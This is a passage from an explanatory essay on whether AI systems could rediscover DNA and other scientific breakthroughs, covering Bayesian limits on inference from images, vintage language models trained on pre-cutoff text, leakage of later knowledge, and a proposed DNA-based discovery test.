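A better reply from defenders is that the rest of the video is more informative than the fall. The video also shows shadows, reflections, light bending in drops of water and perhaps a blue sky. A system might use these to work out how light behaves, arrive at the theory of electromagnetism, and go on to relativity, which is roughly the route Einstein took. It might also treat the apple's existence as evidence for quantum mechanics, because under classical physics the electrons in its atoms would radiate away their energy and spiral inwards.

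One commenter under *That Alien Message* listed what an AI might learn from video of a falling rock, including the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the rock's composition and the design of the camera. Several of these need information that the video lacks. The AI could measure gravity only in terms of pixels and frames unless it knew the size of the rock and the time between frames. It would also have trouble identifying the rock's composition, because an ordinary camera reduces the spectrum of light at each point to three numbers, for red, green and blue, and so loses most of the fine detail that astronomers use to recognize chemical elements in stars.

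Another commenter asked for a proof of concept, perhaps with a limited version of Solomonoff induction. Yudkowsky answered that any AI able to pass such a test would be extremely dangerous unless people had already worked out how to make it friendly, so the claim is supported only by argument.

How convincing Yudkowsky's claim is depends on how strongly one reads it. titotal takes it to mean that the AI would give general relativity a fairly high probability, and the objections to that seem decisive. On a weaker reading, the AI merely includes the theory among its hypotheses, and one of titotal's own examples supports this. Einstein based general relativity on the observation that someone in a closed room cannot tell gravity from the acceleration of a spaceship. A system that noticed this and knew enough geometry could well have reached the theory as one possibility among a great many.

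### Applying the argument to DNA

Yudkowsky accepts some limits on inference even for an ideal reasoner. One is that an observation carries no information about a quantity with which it has exactly zero correlation, across all the worlds the reasoner considers probable. This matters more for DNA than anything in the dispute about apples. Bayes' rule for comparing two hypotheses shows why:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

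The prior odds are how much more probable one hypothesis is than another before we see the evidence, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose a system uses a million photographs of plants and animals to compare two hypotheses about heredity, one with DNA and one with a similar chain molecule built on a different sugar. Suppose also that it starts with odds of 10 to 1 in favour of DNA. If plants and animals would look the same under both chemistries, each photograph is equally probable under both hypotheses, so its likelihood ratio is 1. After a million photographs, the odds are still 10 to 1. A more intelligent system would get the same result, because the calculation is already correct.

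The ratio might not be exactly 1. The choice of molecule could affect how easily sunlight damages genes, for instance, and so how much pigment animals have in their skin. If each photograph were 0.01% more probable under DNA, about 69,000 independent photographs would multiply the odds by 1,000. But photographs of life on Earth are far from independent, because the organisms share ancestors and all use the same chemistry, so after a while each new picture mostly repeats what earlier ones showed. The system would also have to calculate the probabilities to better than one part in 10,000 to know which hypothesis made the pictures more probable.

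Pictures can be much more informative about other parts of the discovery. For example, a system might be given photographs of pea plants, labelled with each plant's parents. If traits mixed permanently like paint, two green-podded hybrids might produce a yellow-podded offspring only once in 1,000 times, whereas with Mendel's factors it would happen one time in four. A single yellow-podded plant would then favour factors by a likelihood ratio of 0.25 ÷ 0.001 = 250. So the system might discover from such photographs that heredity works through discrete factors, without learning anything about what they are made of.

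In Yudkowsky's story, the humans infer from the aliens' behaviour that the aliens probably evolved asexually, with occasional exchanges of genetic material. They work out the aliens' equivalent of protein chemistry only after gaining access to the aliens' internet and reading some of their physics papers.

Chemical measurements can distinguish between hypotheses that photographs can't. For example, Chargaff found that DNA contains nearly equal amounts of A and T. If, for illustration, such close agreement has a probability of 0.9 when the two bases pair and 0.1 when they don't, one measurement multiplies the odds of pairing by 9, and three independent measurements multiply them by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. A system would still have to know that the substance existed before it could measure it.

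### Having DNA on the list

A system that can enumerate chain molecules will eventually list DNA, much as a monkey at a typewriter, in titotal's example, could write down Newton's law without having deduced it. To have grounds for choosing DNA, the system needs evidence in proportion to the length of its list. If it has a trillion equally probable candidates, it needs a likelihood ratio of about a trillion in favour of DNA over the rest just to reach even odds. That is about 40 bits, less than the data in two pixels of an ordinary colour image, but those bits must help distinguish DNA from the other candidates.

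If the prior odds favoured DNA strongly enough, the AI would need less evidence to identify it. The simplicity prior doesn't directly favour DNA, because DNA is not part of the short program that states the laws of physics. Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner would have to simulate every universe with simple physics, find the ones that contain its photographs, and see what the organisms in them use for heredity. Whether it found DNA to be the most likely answer would depend on which of DNA's features are accidents of history.

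A list of candidate structures is still worth having because, as the X-ray work showed, some data are of little use until somebody has proposed a structure to compare them with. If a system can make measurements, it can also use the list to choose the measurement that would best distinguish the candidates.

### The cost of calculating chemistry

The fourth premise, unlimited computing power, is false for any real machine. In principle, the equations of quantum mechanics determine how atoms combine, so a system given these equations could calculate the properties of any molecule without chemical experiments. In practice, the exact calculation is feasible only for the smallest molecules.

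The difficulty comes from the electrons, which all repel one another, so nobody can solve the equations for one electron at a time. Even without its sugar, its phosphate or the surrounding water, the base adenine has 70 electrons. If a computer divides space coarsely, into 10 positions along each of three dimensions, each electron has 1,000 possible positions. A table with one entry for every arrangement of all 70 would have 1,000⁷⁰ = 10²¹⁰ entries. Electrons are interchangeable, which shortens the table a great deal, but it would still have far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

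Chemists use approximations instead of exact solutions. One common method takes about a thousand times as long when a molecule has ten times as many electrons, which is manageable for molecules like adenine, and a superintelligence might well invent better methods. Many questions about DNA also need much less than an exact solution. Watson, for example, found the base pairs by fitting cardboard shapes together.

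But those shapes were based on earlier chemical measurements. Researchers also check their approximate methods against experiments, because an approximation that works well for one kind of molecule may be badly wrong for another. A system without measurements could compare its approximations only with one another and with exact results for very small molecules. It might still derive a good deal of chemistry, but it would be less sure which results to trust.

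Chaos sets a different kind of limit, because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, give the example of weather forecasts, which after about 10 days become worse than guesses from historical averages. If an error doubles every day, measurements ten times as precise extend the forecast by only a little over three days. Quantum mechanics also guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms that no degree of intelligence can remove.

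This would be a serious obstacle for a system that tried to derive DNA by simulating the early Earth from its starting conditions. But Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when individual events aren't. A system might therefore be able to calculate what share of planets like ours end up with DNA without predicting what happened on any one of them. Some chaotic systems, though, can settle into different patterns of behaviour depending on how they begin, and then even the statistics may be unpredictable. If the origin of life was like that, the simulation would leave several hereditary chemistries possible.

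Chaos is much less of a problem for someone who can examine a living cell, because a chemist can identify the cell's DNA without knowing what accidents produced it.

### The need for experiments

titotal concludes that an AI could deduce the laws of physics much faster than people did if it had the same information, but not without the experiments. Experiments are more than a way of gathering additional data. A commenter made this point under *That Alien Message* in 2008. To learn what happens when a rock falls, one has to drop it and compare it with a rock that nobody dropped. Avery's enzyme tests were comparisons of this kind, and no amount of footage of sick mice would include them.

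Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treats the need for experiments as a question of economics in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. In the same way, Amodei argues, extra intelligence is worth less when something else is holding up the work. He thinks three things hold up biology:

- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells take days or weeks to grow, and experiments on animals can take months. Many experiments also have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
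- **A shortage of good data.** Biologists often have plenty of measurements but few that isolate the effect they are interested in from everything else going on in the cell.
- **Complexity.** The parts of a living system affect one another in so many ways that it is hard to change one and predict the result.

Amodei gives the example of particle physics, where physicists have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

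He nevertheless expects AI to speed up biology enormously, because he imagines it as a biologist rather than a program for analysing other people's data. It would design experiments, run them through robots or human assistants, and invent new methods of measurement. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually of a technique, drives more than half of progress in biology, and that with more talented researchers such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. As evidence, he points out that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, and that many could have been made years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

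The essay offers these as guesses, and they come from a former biologist who sells AI. It is also hard to tell in hindsight which discoveries could have been made earlier, because people tend to forget the failures that looked equally promising at the time.

The history of DNA partly supports Amodei. Sixteen years passed between Griffith's experiment and Avery's paper, although the bacteria they used grow overnight. Part of the delay was unavoidable laboratory work, but much of it came from doubts about Griffith's result and the belief that genes must be protein. An AI that could direct a laboratory and already considered DNA a candidate for the genetic material would have had reason to try the enzyme test much sooner.

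## Language models trained only on texts from before a discovery

An experiment would be more convincing than any argument about ideal reasoners. Researchers can't reliably make a modern language model forget DNA, but they can train a new one only on text written before people knew what DNA does. Several groups have built vintage language models, which are trained only on text from before a chosen date, and some people want to use them to test whether AI can make major scientific discoveries by itself.

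### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train a system only on material from 1911 or earlier and see whether it could arrive at something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. If it could, he said, "that would be AGI", or artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities.

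A cutoff of 1911 leaves in some of Einstein's own work. He published the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model that had read both papers would already have the main physical idea and would mostly lack the mathematics. (The papers are in German, so a model trained on English text could easily miss them.)

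General relativity is also a convenient target because Einstein needed no new experiments to find it, whereas the discoverers of DNA needed many. A more detailed version of the Einstein test deals with this by giving the AI a team of human research assistants. Experts choose a past breakthrough without telling the AI's developers which one, collect what people knew before it, and explain which problems scientists of the time couldn't solve. The AI can then ask for experiments, and the team supplies the results of any that scientists of the time could have done. If an experiment wasn't possible then, the AI may design a different approach, and the team has to carry it out. The AI passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery or goes beyond it.

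The experts would have to explain the problem without hinting at the answer, which is difficult when they know it. In *AI Like It's 1930*, Bilder (2025) suggested barring prompts that contain any information, terminology or ideas newer than the model's cutoff.

Two alternatives are cheaper than training a model on old text. Thomas Wolf (2025), in *The Einstein AI model*, suggested testing models on a recent discovery they should not yet know about. This avoids the need for an old corpus, but it can't be used for DNA. The other alternative is to tell a modern model to act as if it were living in the past. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reproduces a prompt that tells the model its memory ends on a certain date and that it must assume it has learned nothing later. The model still has the later knowledge, though, and nobody can be sure it isn't using it. A model trained only on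 old text "has no posterior knowledge to suppress", as Kocur (2026) puts it in *Wieszcz-XIX*.

### GPT-1900

Michael Hla has tried something close to a small Einstein test. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with about 3.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 22 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of text from before 1900. Hla's *GPT-1905* describes a sister model trained on about 40 billion tokens of books and newspapers from before 1905. That text covers Max Planck's early work on radiation but not special relativity.

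Hla's prompts gave GPT-1900 both the observations that had puzzled physicists and the assumptions it should reject. A modern language model judged the answers. Some were partly right, but Hla questioned how much credit the model deserved.

Those doubts seem justified, because knowing which assumption to give up is often most of the discovery. The equivalent for DNA would be to describe Griffith's experiment to a model and add that genes are not made of protein. That would leave only a few candidates, such as nucleic acids and polysaccharides, so a model that picked one at random would have a fair chance of being right. A judge that knows the modern theory can also read it into a vague answer.

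### talkie

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose that cutoff because works from before then are in the public domain in the United States.

They hope to find out whether vintage models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. So far they have only tested whether a model trained on texts from before digital computers can learn to program one. They showed their models a few short Python programs, then gave them 100 attempts at each problem in a standard test.

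All the correct solutions were either one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the most interesting one, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. It wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. Their vintage models improve slowly at the test as they get larger, but remain far behind models trained on the web.

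The test counts a problem as solved if any of the 100 attempts works. This is reasonable for programs, because a computer can run all 100 and see which are correct, but it would be much less reasonable for hypotheses about heredity, because somebody would have to do experiments to find the good one.

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they hoped to release a model that summer at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The model does not seem to have appeared by early October. In June, talkie's public collection listed only 13-billion-parameter models, and in September *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) still tested the original size.

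### TypewriterLM

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, put more effort into checking whether a vintage model's knowledge stops at its cutoff. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of that text comes from Harvard Library's books.

Researchers took 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering the years 1700 to 2025, and measured the probability each model assigned to a description of the event together with its year. The vintage models assigned lower probabilities to events from around their cutoffs onwards, while a modern model showed no such drop. This is good evidence that most later text is missing from the vintage models' training data, but an average over many events can fail to reveal a few later texts that were included by mistake.

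The researchers also asked the models directly about 1,744 of the events. Under the strict standard, a model had to give the right year and add a correct fact that was not in the question. For events after the cutoff, the ideal score is zero. No model got more than 0.1% of these right under the strict standard, or more than 0.9% under a looser one that ignored the year.

The vintage models did not do very well on events before their cutoffs either. The table gives each model's best strict score and its score on HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene from four options.

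| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Tokens of text | HellaSwag | Earlier events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 32.3% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 36.1% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 49.8% | 34.5% |

Random guessing scores 25% on HellaSwag. GPT-2 XL, a modern model from 2019 with only 1.6 billion parameters, scores 48.8%, about the same as talkie. Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, scores 65.9%.

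### How later knowledge gets in

A low leakage score is partly a sign of a weak model, because a model that recalls few events can't leak many. The score is also poor evidence of whether later knowledge of a particular subject has leaked. talkie scored 0.0% on later events under the strict standard, but Levine and colleagues report that it can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list several of his laws.

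Wrong dates are one cause of leaks. Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way library catalogues date journals and other series. A catalogue may give the year the series began, so a volume from decades later passes the filter. This could easily ruin a test of whether a model could discover DNA. *Nature* began publication in 1869, the year Miescher discovered nuclein, so a filter that relied on that date would accept the 1953 volume containing Watson and Crick's paper.

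Newer editions of old works are another cause, since they can have modern introductions and footnotes. While building a corpus of Polish text from 1800 to 1918, Kocur found 79 translations still in copyright and 11 volumes of Proust in a translation from the late 1930s. Kocur also found 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions, none of which had a catalogue date showing that it was modern.

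Searching for modern words is a less reliable way to find later texts than one might expect. Kocur had to take "stalin" off the list of suspicious words because it appeared as a surname in the press in 1914, and a search of old books for "double helix" would probably return descriptions of staircases. Later years can also appear in old texts, as when a loan from 1908 ran until 1968 or when text-recognition software misread 1289 as 1989 in an encyclopedia.

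The translations and the Proust volumes made up only 0.04% of Kocur's corpus. But the same share of talkie's 260 billion tokens would be about 100 million tokens, far more than the first paper on the double helix, which is a page long.

Later knowledge can also enter a model after the main training, when developers teach it to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues used modern Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to chat with it, and the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in the style of internet lists after this training. Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, limiting each example answer to words from one old source passage, plus common function words like "the". A DNA test would need similar care, because a judge model trained on molecular biology might reward answers that sound like molecular biology.

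### Why failure is hard to interpret

If a vintage model passes every check for leakage but discovers nothing, the discovery might need something that language models lack, as Zahavy argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). The model might also just be weak.

Models trained only on old texts are weak partly because there is not much old text. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as talkie was trained on. TypewriterLM's training had to go through its whole corpus more than twice to reach even 140 billion tokens.

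The text is also full of errors, because software read it from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. For a given amount of computing, text from conventional recognition software gave only 30% of the performance of human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. They found newer recognition software makes fewer mistakes but sometimes inserts modern facts, which is worse for this purpose.

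Some of these models' apparent weakness comes from the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of HellaSwag in the prose of around 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while GPT-2 XL's fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a model they built with the same design and the same amount of computing, but trained on web text. On average, talkie did worse, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 closed about half of the gap.

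Results also depend heavily on how a model is questioned. Underwood and colleagues wrote 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, mostly with answers from texts of the period. When they measured how much probability each model gave the right answer relative to wrong ones, talkie beat every other model tested this way, including one with 72 billion parameters. But when the models wrote their own answers to the knowledge questions, talkie's chat version scored 22.6 out of 100 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. A vintage model may therefore have learned a good deal that it can't express in a written answer.

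Failure by today's vintage models is therefore weak evidence about what a very capable AI could do. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be much better than today's vintage models but still far worse than the best models of 2026. Developers could perhaps close more of the gap by training a vintage model's reasoning on mathematics problems and logic puzzles that contain no later facts, though they would have to check that these don't teach later methods.

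### A test for DNA

Nobody seems to have published a DNA version of the Einstein test. It would have a great advantage over the general relativity version because the discovery comes in parts of very different difficulty. A weak model could pass the easy parts, and its results there would help testers interpret its failures on the hard ones.

The first part could be tried with models that already exist. Hardly anyone noticed Mendel's work before 1900, so GPT-1900's training data probably contains very little about it. Testers could give the model Mendel's results. When he crossed peas with green pods and peas with yellow pods, all the offspring had green pods, and the next generation had 428 plants with green pods and 152 with yellow. Testers could then ask what will happen when each of the green-podded plants in that generation fertilizes itself. If every plant has two copies of a factor,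 about a third of these plants should have only green-podded offspring, and the rest should have both kinds. A numerical prediction like this is easier to mark than an explanation, which a judge might interpret too generously.

GPT-1905 could then try Sturtevant's problem from 1913. Testers would tell it how often pairs of fruit fly traits separate and ask it to predict the frequency for a pair they had left out. A model that arranged the genes along a line could estimate it well.

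The rest of the discovery needs later cutoffs. Three seem especially useful: the end of 1930, because talkie already exists and the text is free to use; the end of 1943, just before Avery's group published; and the end of 1952, before the double helix. This is roughly what a model would find in each corpus:

| Claim | End of 1930 | End of 1943 | End of 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete factors | Known | Known | Known |
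| Linear text | Order of genes known | Order of genes known | Also known that the proportions of bases vary |
| Nucleic acid | Griffith's experiment, unexplained | Also Alloway's active extract | Avery's result, still disputed |
| Double helix | Parts of the molecule, but no good X-ray data | Astbury's photographs | Most of the chemistry, but not the King's data |
| Meaning of triplets | Nothing direct | Nothing direct | Nothing direct |

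The two later corpora would be harder to build because much of the text is still in copyright, but building them may still be possible. Luo and colleagues mention Ranke-4B, a family of models that economic historians trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

Testers should also give the model the relevant papers rather than rely on its memory. If talkie can recall only a third of the major events before its cutoff, it probably can't recall the details of a 1928 paper on pneumococci, which a human scientist would have looked up. Choosing the papers is difficult, because a folder that contained only Griffith, Levene and a paper on staining chromosomes would be a very strong hint. It would be fairer to let the model search a whole library of the period, or to mix the important papers with many others that seemed just as promising at the time.

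The training library should keep the mistakes of its time. A corpus that ends in 1943 contains Levene's claim that DNA repeats the same block of four bases, and Stanley's report that a virus was made of protein. Removing these would give the model help that Avery never had. The 1952 corpus would include *General Genetics*, a standard university textbook published that year, according to PLOS. Testers could then see whether the model's answers followed its textbooks more than Avery's data.

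#### Experiments the model may ask for

The 1943 cutoff is probably the best test of whether a model can identify the genetic material. The testers describe Griffith's mice and Alloway's extract and ask what the active substance is, without mentioning enzymes. If the model asks about treating the extract with an enzyme that digests protein, they can give it the result from the 1944 paper. They would need a laboratory for any experiment that nobody has done, but pneumococci are still available. The number of experiments a model asks for would also be informative, because a model that asks for every possible treatment has done much less than one that asks for the three or four that matter.

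The test with a 1952 cutoff measures whether a model can work out DNA's structure, and testers should run it twice. In one run, the model gets only published material, as Pauling did. In the other, it also gets the measurements from King's College London, including the symmetry of the A form. The difference between the two runs would show how much the result depended on the data, and any remaining difference between models would show how much it depended on reasoning.

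Some of the material from King's is misleading, and testers would have to decide whether to include it. Science History Institute's *The Day the Helix Was Pronounced Dead* describes a card from King's that announced the death of the helix. The card referred only to the crystalline A form. Franklin worked on that form while Wilkins worked separately on the B form, which made it harder to see how the two fitted together. A model with both sets of data would therefore have an easier task than either researcher.

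#### Scoring the answers

Each of the five claims should be scored separately, and the scoring should allow for luck, because the double helix is easier to guess than it looks. Suppose a model guesses at random whether there are two chains or three, whether the bases are inside or outside, whether the chains run in the same direction or opposite ones, and how the bases pair. There are four options for the pairing, since each base could pair with its own kind or the four bases could be split into two pairs in one of three ways. The model will get everything right about once in 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 = 32 attempts. If the testers collect 1,000 answers and pick out the best, they will find about 31 that are right by chance.

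Testers could avoid this by asking the model for a ranked list with probabilities before and after giving it the evidence. A model that gives DNA a probability of 5% as the genetic material and then raises it to 60% after the enzyme results has learned something from them. If a model trained on texts up to 1930, when nearly all experts favoured protein, starts at 95%, the testers should look for a leak. For models that write poor answers, they could compare the probabilities the model assigns to a correct sentence and several wrong ones, as Underwood and colleagues did.

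Another check is to give some copies of the 1952 model Chargaff's real figures and others a false set in which A matches C and G matches T. A model that is reasoning from the figures should pair A with C when given the false set, or at least point out that the shapes don't fit. If it confidently pairs A with T with either set, the answer may have been in its training texts.

Judges would also need to know the vocabulary of the period. In 1930 biochemists usually called DNA "thymonucleic acid", after the thymus glands from which they extracted it, so that name would be a correct answer. If the model answered "DNA" instead, judges would have reason to suspect that its training data included later texts.

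Claims about what each triplet means are the easiest to score, because biologists know all 64 answers. A model that had worked out only that the code uses triplets could answer "leucine" every time and get six right. To do much better, it would need someone to run an experiment like Nirenberg and Matthaei's, and then dozens more.

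## Whether learning from human writing limits what a machine can discover

Vintage models such as GPT-1900 and talkie are too weak to show what a very capable AI could do. A more general argument, which would also apply to much stronger models, is that a system that learns only from text can rearrange and extend what people have written but can't come up with the basic ideas of a new theory. If so, a model of any size trained on everything in print by 1952 might fail to discover the double helix.

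### Zahavy's argument

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine. In it, a scientist jumps from sense experience to a set of axioms, then deduces consequences to test against experience. Zahavy uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of inference into induction, abduction and deduction to ask which of these steps a language model could manage. A chemist uses induction when she measures DNA from many species and concludes that the amounts of A and T are always nearly equal. She uses abduction when she guesses that every A is attached to a T, and deduction when she works out one strand from the other by that rule.

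Zahavy's case against language models then has five premises:

1. They are good at induction and are rapidly getting better at deduction.
2. Induction could not have produced general relativity, because there was almost no data that called for it.
3. Deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction needs axioms to start from.
4. Einstein therefore needed abduction, and his depended on imagining physical sensations.
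5. A model that has learned only from text has no such sensations to draw on.

Few people would now dispute the first premise. Zahavy even thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity if given Einstein's physical assumptions. It might also avoid the mistake that delayed Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann by two years. In 1913 they had nearly the right equations but wrongly concluded that these disagreed with Newton's law when gravity is weak.

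The second premise is convincing for general relativity. Newton's theory had one known anomaly, the drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet they called Vulcan. A system trained to reduce its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct, and adding a planet would have looked simpler than curving space. But the premise is less convincing for DNA. Griffith's bacteria changed type, which no accepted theory predicted, and Chargaff's measurements contradicted Levene's repeating block. The discoverers of DNA had plenty of surprising data, even if they often misread it.

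Deduction also contributed more to the discovery of DNA's structure than the third premise might suggest. Crick deduced from the symmetry of the crystals that the chains run in opposite directions, which Franklin had missed. A model that reasoned reliably from known facts would have had an advantage there.

The last two premises are the most doubtful. Einstein imagined what someone would feel while falling from a roof or standing in an accelerating elevator. Zahavy calls this manipulative abduction, or thinking by doing. Watson did it even more literally when he pushed cardboard cutouts of the bases around a table. But Watson was checking whether the outlines matched, and a computer program can rotate and compare outlines without feeling anything. A model restricted to prose might do this badly, but one that can write and run code has a reasonable substitute for the cardboard cutouts.

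Zahavy similarly suggests giving AI systems world models, simulated environments they can act in. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, a system would have to be able to cut the elevator's cable, not just watch a video of an elevator. He limits the proposal to the physical sciences and notes that some of the intuitions behind great discoveries did not come from the senses. Kepler, for instance, had a Neoplatonic belief that the Sun must be at the centre, and a system could pick up a belief like that from books.

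The word "abduction" also covers both thinking of an explanation for a surprising result and inventing concepts that no existing language can express. Zahavy accepts that ARC-AGI puzzles require the first kind. The solver has to infer a hidden rule from two to five pairs of coloured grids. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the puzzles, verified a score of 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on the original version in July 2026. Developers have had years to practise on such puzzles, so the score may overstate the models' ability, but it is hard to reconcile with a complete inability to perform this kind of abduction. Nobody has comparable evidence for the second kind. The double helix needed less of it than general relativity did, because Watson and Crick described their structure entirely in terms of known atoms, bonds and angles.

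### Prediction without theory

In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) raise a related worry about the direction of AI research in physics. People went from predicting patterns, as Mayan astronomers did, to laws that fit the data, like Kepler's, and then to theories based on principles, like Newton's. The best-known AI systems have gone the other way. Early ones, such as BACON and Eureqa, searched for explicit equations. More recent ones, such as AlphaFold and GraphCast, predict protein shapes and the weather very accurately without producing explicit laws.

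Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks. They give examples of AI contributions to the first two and put a question mark under the third. They think AI lacks the skill of asking the right question or finding the right principle. They argue that a system that only predicts has no theory that could reach a crisis, so its developers can only retrain it.

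They caution that the trend is rough and reflects what researchers have chosen to build, and that historical discoverers don't fit the stages neatly. Kepler thought he was explaining the planets' motion, and Maxwell reached his equations with the help of a mechanical model that physicists later dropped.

AlphaFold and GraphCast learned mainly from measurements, and they lack explicit theories because their builders rewarded accurate predictions. They therefore do not show that learning from human writing limits what a machine can discover. Similarly, a neural network trained on Mendel's records might predict the colour of the next generation's pods very well while nobody could find anything in it that corresponded to Mendel's hereditary factors.

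The double helix would probably count as a new solution in this scheme, since it is a particular structure that obeys known chemistry. That makes DNA a more promising target for AI than a new theory of gravity. Shalyt and colleagues note that some solutions have consequences far beyond their category, as when a solution to Einstein's equations revealed black holes.

### Facts that appear only once

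In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) use statistics to connect a model's ability to discover things with the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. They call these facts monofacts.

The connection relies on the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians use to judge how much a sample has missed. Suppose a biologist picks ten papers on heredity at random. Four are about peas, three are about fruit flies, and there is one each about maize, mice and snails. The estimated chance that the next paper will be about an organism not yet on the list is the number of organisms seen once, divided by the size of the sample:

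3 ÷ 10 = 30%

Only three of the ten papers, those on maize, mice and snails, are about an organism that would be new to someone who had read the other nine.

In 2024 Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this estimate to explain why language models hallucinate, or produce fluent but false statements. They considered a calibrated model, whose probabilities match how often things are true. If 30% of the statements in its training data are monofacts, the model should assign roughly 30% of its probability to statements it has never seen. They also assumed that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Nearly all of the 30% then goes to false statements, so the model discovers almost nothing.

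Uzunoglu and colleagues suppose that there is a frontier of plausible unseen statements, each with a probability between α and β of being true, instead of assuming that all unseen statements are equally likely. Among a model's statements from the frontier, the expected ratio of discoveries to falsehoods is then between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If α is 0.1 and β is 0.25, the model should produce between three and nine falsehoods for every discovery.

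They also derive limits on how often discoveries occur. Let m be the share of monofacts, and let ρ be the share of the model's unseen statements that fall outside the frontier. If the model is well calibrated and the sample is large, the probability that a statement is a discovery is:

- at most β × m
- at least α × (1 − ρ) × m

With m = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, that gives between 1.5% and 7.5%. A calibrated model whose training data repeated every fact many times would rarely say anything new, true or false.

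To test this, they trained models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared only once (monofacts), then asked for materials that had entered a database after the training data ended. With 16 attempts at each material, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b found the right formula for 21.3% of them when no training examples were monofacts and 27.8% when all were. The effect remained when they held the variety of the training data constant, but it disappeared when they trained the model on the same examples several times, which made the model less well calibrated.

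The information in the question made a larger difference. In the main tests, the model received the target's properties and a description of its crystal structure with the composition removed. When it received only the list of elements, its score fell from 27.8% to 13.9%. When it also received a chain of reasoning by Claude Opus 5, which had seen the answer, its score rose to 97.3%.

The theorem assumes that the training data contain only truths, which was not true of biology in 1943. It also assumes a fixed, finite list of possible statements, so it does not cover the invention of new concepts. DNA's role could have been on such a list, since biochemists in 1930 already had the words to say that genes are made of thymonucleic acid. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are difficult to estimate in practice, so we can't use the formulas to calculate how likely any real model is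 to discover anything.

A low rate of discovery also matters less if the system can check its own statements. If each statement has a 1.5% chance of being a discovery, 100 independent statements would include at least one discovery about 78% of the time, but the system would still have to identify it.

### Disguising or removing the answer

Researchers have also tried to test modern models on problems whose answers they shouldn't be able to recall. In a workshop paper, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues proposed rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without technical terms, a method they call *AInstein*. This leaves all of the model's knowledge in place, so a strong model might recognize the puzzle. For example, a model asked how a long chain made of four kinds of link might copy itself will immediately identify DNA.

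The scores in the full paper, *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025), come from recent research problems instead. A language model condensed the abstracts of 1,214 papers from a 2025 machine learning conference into problem statements that left out the solutions. Other models, whose training data ended before the papers were due, then proposed solutions and revised them after criticism. A judge model accepted more than 70% of the proposals, but fewer than 19% closely matched the published method. In a separate blind comparison on newer problems, 20 experts rated the models' proposals as better solutions than the human ones in 73.5% of the cases where they had a preference.

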